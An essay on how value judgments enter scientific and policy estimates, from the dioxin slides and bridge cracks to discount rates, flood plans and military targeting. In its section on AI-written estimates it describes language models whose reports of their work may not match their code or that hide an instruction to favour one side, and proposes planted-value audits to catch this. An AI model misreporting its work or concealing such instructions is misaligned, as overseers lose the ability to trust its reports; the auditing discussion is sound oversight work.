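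Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 for EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who did the 1990 count disagreed about how to classify the growths, so they settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is. One who calls them all cancer will make it look more dangerous, which could lead to needlessly expensive rules. Hiding which rats received which dose would reduce this problem if borderline growths were equally common in every group, but most were on slides from the two higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those slides by the visible liver damage.

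The researchers also had to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in cancer, which some scientists took as evidence of a safe level. They added that nearly all the cancerous livers at the higher doses were badly damaged, so the damage might have caused the tumours. Others replied that each dose was tested on only 50 female rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group that size would have half an extra case on average, far too few to detect. Countries that assumed a safe level allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

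Douglas thinks that values matter when the evidence leaves a question open and a researcher has to choose which mistake to risk. She does not think that values can be evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She accepts that some research, such as work on beams of atoms, may have no foreseeable effect on anyone outside the field.

The unclear photos create the same problem for the bridge. If the software counted all 20 as deep, the chance of a deep crack would be 30 in 200, or 15%. The town closes its bridge at 10%, so it would close the bridge under this labelling rule but keep it open under the other. If the software reported a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, the town still could not tell from it that the answer depends on the rule.

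A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the software should split unclear photos between the two categories instead of forcing each into one. If earlier measurements showed that a third of unclear cracks were deep, it could count each one as a third of a deep crack, which gives a probability of 8.3%. This is a good solution when such measurements exist, but if nobody has measured any unclear cracks, someone still has to choose the fraction.

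### Hedged statements

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid the choice by hedging. Betz wants them to avoid it because he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. He grants that Rudner and Douglas would have a strong case if scientists had to give answers without hedging. For example, the county's engineer could hedge by reporting that the chance of a deep crack is 5% if all the unclear cracks are shallow and 15% if all of them are deep.

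| Owner | Closes the bridge at | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway authority | 3% | Close | Close |
| Town | 10% | Keep open | Close |
| Farmer | 30% | Keep open | Keep open |

The highway authority and the farmer can ignore the labelling problem because their decisions don't depend on it. The town has to decide how cautious to be, or pay someone to measure the crack. Betz wants this result because it leaves that choice to the town rather than the engineer.

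Douglas had already objected to this kind of defence in a 2009 book. She argued that even a statement of uncertainty can be wrong, so a scientist must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns, and that if necessary they can say they don't know. His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors on uncertainty, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the highest level, authors give a full probability distribution, and at the lowest they report that scientists understand the process poorly.

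Betz is probably right that an analyst can nearly always find something safe to say, but safer statements are usually less useful. "The chance of a deep crack is between 0% and 100%" is true but helps none of the three owners. An engineer who wants to help them has to stop hedging somewhere, and where to stop depends partly on what the owners have at stake. Betz acknowledges a related worry, that overly careful advice might lead to worse decisions, and says it needs more research.

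Hedging also works only for assumptions that someone has noticed. The range of 5% to 15% assumes that the 200 photos are a fair comparison and that inspectors classified the other 180 correctly. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the time or ability to identify every uncertainty, but he regards this as a practical obstacle that does not undermine value-free science as an ideal.

### When nobody can trace the choices

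The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that in climate science this obstacle can't be overcome. Parker sets out Winsberg's reasoning in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Scientists estimate how uncertain a climate forecast is partly by comparing the results of many models. Those results depend on decisions that modellers made over decades, such as which physical process to add next and how to simplify it. The evidence often didn't settle these decisions, and Winsberg thinks social values helped settle them. For example, modellers care more about surface temperature and droughts than about the height of some layer of the atmosphere, and this affects which processes they try hardest to get right.

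If scientists knew that a decision had pushed the results in one direction, they could correct for it, as a doctor does with a test that gives too many false alarms. But climate modellers can't do this for every decision, because the decisions interact and other people made many of them long ago. So in Winsberg's view, social values influence the probabilities, and no scientist can remove that influence.

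Parker agrees that evidence often leaves modellers with a choice but doubts that social values usually settle it. A team may add a process because it already has the computer code, because its members are experts on that process, or because a leading team has added it. Parker concludes that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values, though she doesn't claim they have none. She also points out that Jeffrey's supporters can accept that values affect which evidence scientists collect, but they deny that values should affect how scientists judge what that evidence supports.

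Parker's objection is relevant to whether scientists have put their own values into a forecast, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, because a decision made for convenience can still make one kind of error more common. Suppose the bridge software relies on another company's image-recognition model, whose engineers shrank every photo to save computing time. Shrinking blurs thin cracks, so the software misses some. Nobody decided that missing cracks was acceptable, and the county may never learn why it happens.

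The county could still discover the effect without tracing its cause. It could measure the cracks on a few hundred bridges and compare them with the software's estimates. If 12% of the cracks that the software gave a 5% chance of being deep turned out to be deep, the county could correct the estimates. Climate scientists can't check a forecast for 2100 this way before governments have to act. They can compare their models with past climate, but this is a weaker test because they also used past observations to adjust the models. Untraceable choices are most troubling in forecasts that can't be checked against outcomes for decades.

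### The argument applied to algorithms

Justin Biddle and Gabbrielle Johnson have extended the argument to programs that predict reoffending. Biddle emphasises that designers face trade-offs throughout development and that how they resolve them reflects values. Johnson argues that a machine-learning program's output, like a scientist's conclusion, is an uncertain inference from past cases, so it carries inductive risk too. On this view, someone who looks for values only in the training data and the final decision will miss those in the program's design.

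Researchers built the officials' ten-to-one ratio into the training of Philadelphia's murder forecasting model. A judge who used its yes-or-no forecasts for bail could not apply a different ratio, but could have done so with a probability. Even then, it would have been the probability of a murder *charge*, because the researchers had already chosen charges as the outcome to predict.

Alternative judgments are easier to test in software than they were in the rat study. Re-examining the slides took a team of seven pathologists, while the county can rerun its program with unclear photos counted as deep in a few minutes. Developers who keep the original data and record their choices can test many more alternatives than a laboratory can, though they still have to think of them. A buyer who receives only the finished scores can't test any alternatives.

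### Which choices an overseer can make

Overseers can most easily take over choices that an analyst applies to a finished estimate, such as the threshold for closing a bridge or the money value of a life in a flood plan. The analyst can calculate the result for any setting the overseer prefers, and judging how much worse a collapse is than a closed road does not require an engineer. The part of the discount rate that favours people alive now is another such choice, because changing it requires no new evidence.

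It also makes sense for an overseer to choose the outcome that a model predicts, but only at the start. A hospital that commissions a model can ask for one that predicts illness instead of spending, but once it has bought a model, it can usually only find out what the model predicts.

For many technical choices, an overseer can reasonably expect only disclosure. A county council can't reclassify ambiguous photos or judge whether 200 past cases are a fair comparison, but it can learn that engineers made those choices and how much the estimate changes under the main alternatives. If the recommendation also changes, as it does for the town, the overseer should decide which error to risk, even though the choice looks technical. The engineer needs to know the town's threshold to tell whether the recommendation changes.

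Some choices were never recorded, or have effects that nobody can separate. Some of these lie in old computer code, and others in the training of a language model that enters £12m for a life when nobody has specified a value. An analyst can't list these choices for an overseer, and the best available substitute is to test the system's results. Analysts can compare its estimates with later outcomes. Where there is no outcome to check, they can look for settings that the system enters without being asked.

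## Ways to show overseers the value judgments

Analysts can show overseers many of the value judgments by listing them beside the result. Other methods help when people disagree about the settings, or when the analyst may have missed some. All of these methods take time, and few experiments have tested whether they change decisions.

### A register of value parameters

A register is a table with a row for each value parameter. Each row lists the parameter's setting, who chose it, the plausible alternatives and how they would change the result.

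Suppose that the minister would pay for either of the two flood plans now, but neither would save any lives until year 20. An analyst values each life at £12m and discounts it at 3.5% a year. Plan A, which costs £80m and saves 10 lives, then has a net benefit of −£20m. Plan B, which costs £20m and saves 4, has a net benefit of £4m. The analyst recommends B and attaches a one-page register:

| Input | Setting | Who chose it | Alternatives | Effect on the recommendation |
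|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life saved | £12m | Analyst, from a published study | £8m to £24m | A above £19.9m, neither plan below £9.9m |
| Discount rate for lives | 3.5% | Analyst, from the Treasury's standard rate | 0% to 3.5% | A below 0.9% |
| Harms counted | Deaths only | Software default | Add injuries and lost homes | A if it prevents at least £24m more of these harms than B |
| Residents behind the river bank | 300 | Analyst, "to be conservative" | 200 to 300 | Neither plan below about 250 |

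The last row records the assumption that lives saved rise in proportion to the number of residents. It belongs in the register because, without the analyst's caution, the recommendation might have been to build nothing.

The register also makes errors easier to catch. Here the analyst discounted effects on life and health at the rate meant for money. *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026) told analysts to discount these effects at 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. B wins at either rate, but a reader who saw only the net benefits would not have known to check the rate.

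Freeman and Groom include something close to a register in their review of the Treasury's discount rate. For each term in the formula, they list the current value, a plausible range and their recommendation. Combining the ends of those ranges gives a rate between 0% and about 3.1%, before an allowance for risk. Their table doesn't separate forecasts, such as economic growth, from ethical choices, such as pure time preference, so a minister would still need help to see which rows to debate.

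Their table shows an inconsistency. When the Treasury compared people at different times, it treated an extra pound as worth half as much to someone twice as rich. When it compared rich and poor people alive today, it treated that pound as worth only about 41% as much to the richer person. Freeman and Groom recommend using a single setting for both comparisons because the two parameters are conceptually similar. Inconsistencies like this are hard to notice when the settings are in different documents.

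A register can't include choices that nobody noticed, and it usually tests one input at a time, which can miss combinations that matter.

### Switching values

A minister may not know whether a life is worth £12m or £15m, but may be sure that it is worth less than £19.9m. That is enough to choose between the plans. The switching value comes from dividing the extra cost by the extra lives, after discounting:

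switching value = extra cost / (extra lives × discount factor)

Plan A costs £60m more than B and saves six more lives:

| When the plans save lives | Discount rate | Discount factor | Switching value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Any | 1 | £10m |
| Year 20 | 1.5% | 0.7425 | £13.5m |
| Year 20 | 3% | 0.5537 | £18.1m |
| Year 20 | 3.5% | 0.5026 | £19.9m |

British officials already have instructions for this. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project called Willow, which costs £2m to set up and produces a net benefit of £581,000 over five years. The set-up cost could rise by 29%, to £2.58m, before Willow stopped being worthwhile.

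Like many analysts, the Treasury tests the costs that a contractor might get wrong. But Willow also damages the environment, and the example prices that damage at £40,000 in the first year. By the Treasury's figures, that price would have to be about 4.3 times as high to cancel the net benefit. Someone who thinks the true price is twice as high could still support Willow, while someone who thinks it is five times as high should oppose it.

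Switching values work best when the overseer has some view of the input. Few ministers have a sense of whether the elasticity of marginal utility is above or below 1.4. For such inputs, an analyst could first restate the input as a more familiar question, such as how much less an extra pound matters to someone with twice the income.

### Results side by side

An analyst can show combinations of settings by running the calculation under each one. For the flood plans with lives saved in year 20, the recommendations are:

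| Discount rate | £8m per life | £12m per life | £16m per life | £24m per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | B | A | A | A |
| 1.5% | B | B | A | A |
| 3.5% | Neither | B | B | A |

B still ranks first if the value of a life is raised from £12m to £16m, or if the discount rate is lowered from 3.5% to 1.5%. If both are changed, A ranks first. The one-page register would not have revealed this, because it changed only one input at a time.

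Analysts have often given a single figure instead. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy analyses about saving lives, 24 of which put a money value on a life. Only five of those used a range of values. The others each used one figure, from $55,000 to $7m. An official who read just one of those analyses would not have seen how much the analysts disagreed.

The main weakness of this method is that the analyst chooses which settings to show. In the table, A wins in 6 of the 12 combinations. If an analyst who favoured A replaced the £8m column with one for £32m, A would win in 9 of 12, and every cell would still be correct. An overseer should therefore ask for the range before seeing any results, or take it from a published source.

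Advocates can also quote whichever cell suits them. Freeman and Groom argue against testing several discount rates partly because they want the guidance to be unequivocal. One compromise is to set an official rate for the main result and show results at other rates beside it, so that departments can't choose their own rate but ministers can still see how much the result depends on it.

### Exchange rates from past decisions

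When officials won't state a value, an analyst can try to infer one from their past decisions. If a department approved a flood wall costing £6m per life saved and rejected another costing £9m, its implied value of a life is between the two, provided that only lives and money mattered. If it then approves a third wall at £14m, no single value fits all three decisions.

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, provided the raw material for many such comparisons. They collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States and adjusted the estimates to common definitions where they could. The median costs per year of life saved were:

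| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

Saving a year of life cost almost 150 times as much through toxin control as through medicine. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10bn per year of life saved. A legislature that saw a table of these figures might well ask whether it could save more people by moving money between interventions.

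A cost estimate is evidence of someone's values only if they acted on it. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* includes any strategy that reduces a group's risk of early death, whether or not anyone adopted it. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later criticised opponents of regulation for treating the figures as a record of government spending, although agencies had never put many of the costliest rules into effect. Controlling a toxin may also prevent infertility or protect fish, which would make the implied price of a life lower than it looks.

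Even accurate implied rates describe only what officials did. They can show that decisions contradict each other, but not which decision was the mistake.

### Auditing the model and its purpose

All of these methods start from a finished model. In *What Do I Make of Your Latinorum?*, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues (2013) proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. It examines how the output varies with the inputs, as ordinary sensitivity analysis does, but also who built the model, why, and what they took for granted.

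Saltelli and colleagues give seven rules. An auditor should look for models used mainly as rhetoric, for unstated assumptions, and for uncertainty that has been exaggerated or played down. Analysts should find their own weak assumptions before critics do, be open about their methods, and check that their calculations address the right question as well as being correct. Finally, they should vary all the uncertain inputs together. Ten inputs that can each be high or low have 1,024 combinations, and changing one input at a time from a starting point covers only 11 of them.

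An auditor of the flood plans might ask why neither plan moves people away from the river, or why the minister can afford only one. Switching values would not lead the auditor to these questions, because the answers are not part of the calculation.

In 2010 Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued that the sensitivity analysis Nicholas Stern published in defence of his climate review did not support his conclusion, because the results varied too much under plausible settings. The same criticism applies to Stern's opponents, whose estimates depend on similar choices.

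The method requires a skilled and fairly hostile reviewer, and it produces a critique instead of a number. It is also easy to abuse because every model has questionable assumptions. A company that disliked a safety rule could commission an audit and always find something to publish. An overseer can limit this by applying the same audit to the critic's alternative analysis.

### Weighting several goals

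In multi-criteria decision analysis, a group scores each option on several goals, gives each goal a weight, and adds up the weighted scores to get a total for each option. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* (Zamora, Garrison and colleagues, 2021) notes that supporters value the method for its transparency, because decision-makers state their weights openly.

Suppose that the flood plans save lives now. A group scores lives from 0 (none saved) to 1 (10 saved), and cost from 0 (£80m) to 1 (nothing spent). With a weight of 60% on lives and 40% on cost, the totals are

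A = (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.60
B = (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.54.

Option A wins when lives have 60% of the weight and cost has 40%. With equal weights, B wins by 0.575 to 0.50. The weights also imply a price for a life, although nobody stated one. At 60/40, saving one life adds 0.06 to the total and saving £1m adds 0.005, so a life is worth £12m. At 50/50, it is worth £8m.

The price per life also depends on how the group sets up the scale. If someone adds a third plan that costs £160m and saves the same 10 lives as A, the cost scale must extend to £160m. Equal weights then imply £16m per life, and A beats B by 0.75 to 0.64. Adding a plan that nobody should choose changes the recommendation, even though the group's stated weights stay the same.

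Zamora and colleagues warn that weights don't measure trade-offs. A weight indicates only how much someone cares about moving from the bottom to the top of one scale, compared with making the same move on another scale. It is better to ask the group to find two options it considers equally good. If the group is indifferent between saving a life and keeping £12m, that trade-off applies whichever plans are being compared.

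The result may also depend on who chooses and weights the goals. That may not matter much for a single flood defence, but a health insurer that considers 30 or more new medicines a year needs the same benefit to count equally each time. Zamora and colleagues suggest building the score around QALYs, so that the total can be interpreted outside the meeting that produced it.

### Asking the public

An agency can also let citizens set the weights. In public deliberation, it recruits a varied group, gives them time to question experts and argue, and then asks for a decision. For years NICE ran a Citizens Council of about 30 members of the public, who discussed questions such as how much age, severe illness and delay should affect the value of a treatment. An overseer who reads the result can see the weight people chose, the reasons they gave and how much they disagreed.

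Disagreement about values within a group is worth reporting. If half of a group values a life at £6m and the other half at £24m, plan A comes out ahead at the average of £15m when lives are saved now, but half of the group would have chosen plan B.

Ordinary surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but answers about one use of software may not apply to another. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans each about one use of software, which was helping to set insurance premiums, hire staff, sentence offenders or price mortgages. Among other things, some participants chose from four options, ranging from software that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to software that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate.

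Participants' preferences depended heavily on the setting, so a weight that the public chose for mortgages might not suit prisons. They also tended to see unfair results as inaccurate, which makes it hard to weight fairness and accuracy separately. The study took 15 minutes on average and involved no discussion, and the researchers removed the "no preference" option after a pilot. The study is therefore better evidence of first reactions than of what people would decide after thinking it over.

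Deliberation gives people time to think, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the briefing. For example, people asked "How much should we spend to save a life?" are likely to support more spending than people asked "Which services should we cut to save one?" Deliberation also suits lasting settings, such as a discount rate, much better than urgent decisions.

### Estimates written by AI

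When a language model writes the estimate, an overseer can combine several of these methods. The overseer should require the model to list every input that depends on a value judgment in a separate file, with its source and at least one alternative, and to mark any input that nobody specified. For the flood plans, this file would contain the £12m, the 3.5% and the decision to count only deaths.

The overseer's staff can then change the values in the file and rerun the finished code themselves, which keeps the evidence and the calculation fixed. Asking the model to redo the analysis with a different value of life is a weaker test, because the model may also change its data or methods, and nobody could tell which change affected the result.

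Finally, staff can give the same evidence to models from different developers without specifying any values. If one model uses £3m per life and another uses £12m, staff have found a value judgment that the minister should make.

Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text may share default value judgments. In Alexander and Kling's river study, the two newest models both valued clean-ups far more highly than the public did, so their agreement would have wrongly reassured an official who compared only those two.

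The list of inputs may also be incomplete. A model can easily report a number that it typed into the code, but it may not recognise an omission, such as ignoring people downstream, as a choice. Someone may have instructed it to favour one side and not to mention this. A model's account of its work is also generated text, and may not match what the code does. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, many responses mentioned a problem with the data that their code did not deal with.

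A second reviewer, either a person or a different model, can look for value judgments without seeing the first list. Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many choices both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

If the lists have 12 and 10 items and share 8, the estimated total is 15. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. If they share only 4, the estimate is 30 and about 12 are missing. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every choice is equally easy to find. If the reviewers are two similar models, they will probably overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

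Auditors can also test the list by secretly instructing the model to use an unusual value of life, then checking whether the file includes that figure and its origin. If the file leaves out the planted value, overseers have little reason to trust that it includes the others.

### Does disclosure change decisions?

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns uncertain facts rather than values. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. People who saw how uncertain the forecast was made better decisions overall than those who saw only the predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

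Showing ranges doesn't seem to reduce trust in an analyst much. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Disclosing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers.

The most relevant test of showing results side by side is Toma and Bell's (2024) *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, which asked policymakers in US government agencies how much various programmes were worth. When a programme's impact was 10% greater, they valued it only about 3% more. This rose to about 5%, still much less than proportional, when the researchers showed two programmes together or converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected.

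Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The guesses rose too, from about $17 to $18, because people didn't discount the advice enough. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. An analyst who has listed a biased setting in a register might feel the same.

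None of these studies gave officials a list of value parameters. Researchers could test such a list directly by asking officials in advance what value they place on a life, then giving them all an appraisal that uses a different figure, and giving a randomly chosen half the list as well. If the list works, officials who receive it should choose the plan that fits their stated value more often than those who don't.

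### Overload, bargaining, secrecy and blame

A minister with 40 pages to read may ignore one more, and a commander may have only minutes. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For most decisions, an analyst can shorten the register to the inputs whose plausible values could change the recommendation. Urgent decisions leave too little time for useful debate about a casualty factor, so the overseer should review the settings when approving the system and again after a sample of its decisions.

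Publishing the settings also encourages people to bargain over them. HM Treasury commissioned the discount rate review after several stakeholders complained that the rate unfairly undermined long-term schemes. They may have been right, and people affected by a value judgment should be able to challenge it. But officials might choose a rate because of the projects it would approve. Setting the rate on a fixed schedule, before anyone sees the results for a particular project, makes this harder. The government has committed to reviewing the rate every five years, according to the University of York. An agency could also publish a log of every change, with the reason and the date.

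The case for secrecy is stronger in war. If a casualty limit were published, an enemy could work out how many civilians to keep near a commander, and one's own officers could treat the limit as permission. But those are reasons to hide the limit from the public, not from a legislator with security clearance. They also don't justify hiding everything else, since an enemy gains little from learning that a lost leg counts the same as a death on the worksheet, or how often the occupancy estimates have been wrong.

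Commercial secrecy is harder to defend, because it can keep even the customer uninformed. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, points out that the military struggles to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead it to mistake civilians for targets. A buyer can avoid some of this secrecy by requiring access to the settings before signing the contract.

Officials also have personal reasons to avoid writing down a value. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 mock jurors cases in which a company had decided against a safety improvement. Jurors punished companies more severely if they had compared the cost with the lives at stake, even if they had used a higher value of life. A company that never did the calculation could look less callous, though it had given the danger less thought. Officials who expect similar treatment from voters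 will probably prefer vague language. Legislatures can reduce this incentive by requiring every agency to state its figure, so that none stands out for having one.

A register can also become a way to avoid blame. A minister can say the citizens' panel chose the weight, while the panel says it followed the briefing. Naming one person who approved each setting would help. Some agencies may also fill in the form without changing what they do. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's practices don't match its public claims or its audit reports. Auditors who rerun a few estimates from the listed settings would find some of these mismatches.

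### Existing duties to disclose

Britain has had one of the clearest rules about a value parameter. The Treasury's February 2026 guidance required analysts of any project lasting more than 50 years to calculate the result twice, the second time without pure time preference, and explain the difference. For example, a benefit of £100m in year 60 is worth £14.7m today at the standard rates and £19.2m at the reduced rates. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) announced in April that transport appraisals would include such a test. In June, Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the test. They prefer undiscounted benefits, which show when people gain but not how much the ethical choice about time preference affects the result.

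Such rules are important because the Green Book is widely used. According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government money.

In the United States, Circular A-4 tells agencies to present their assumptions openly. It also recommends calculating a switching value, which it calls threshold or break-even analysis, when an agency can't put a money value on an important benefit.

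The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes some software as high-risk, including some systems for hiring and credit scoring. Developers of this software must document their main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises, and the trade-offs they made to meet the law's requirements. This covers many of the value judgments in a risk score, but the full documentation is for regulators, so a rejected applicant may never see it. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

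American lawmakers have started asking for more disclosure about military AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to mission planning. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in June 2026 how a revised policy would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from AI decision support systems. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome such steps but argue that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

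In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discuss what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. The timing of such questions matters because many of the value judgments are made before software suggests anyone to strike. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* explains that in the first phase of the American targeting process, the commander sets priorities, decides what information is needed to identify a target, and delegates authority.

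To uncover the value parameters in a targeting system, a committee with the right clearance could ask:

- How many expected civilian casualties send a strike to a more senior officer, who chose that number, and when did it last change?
- How confident must the system be before it marks a person as a possible target, and how many civilians does the military expect it to mark by mistake?
- When the number of people in a building is uncertain, which end of the range does the system enter?
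- How have its estimates compared with later counts of the dead, including counts by outside groups?
- How many of last year's strikes would have needed higher approval if the casualty limit had been half as high?
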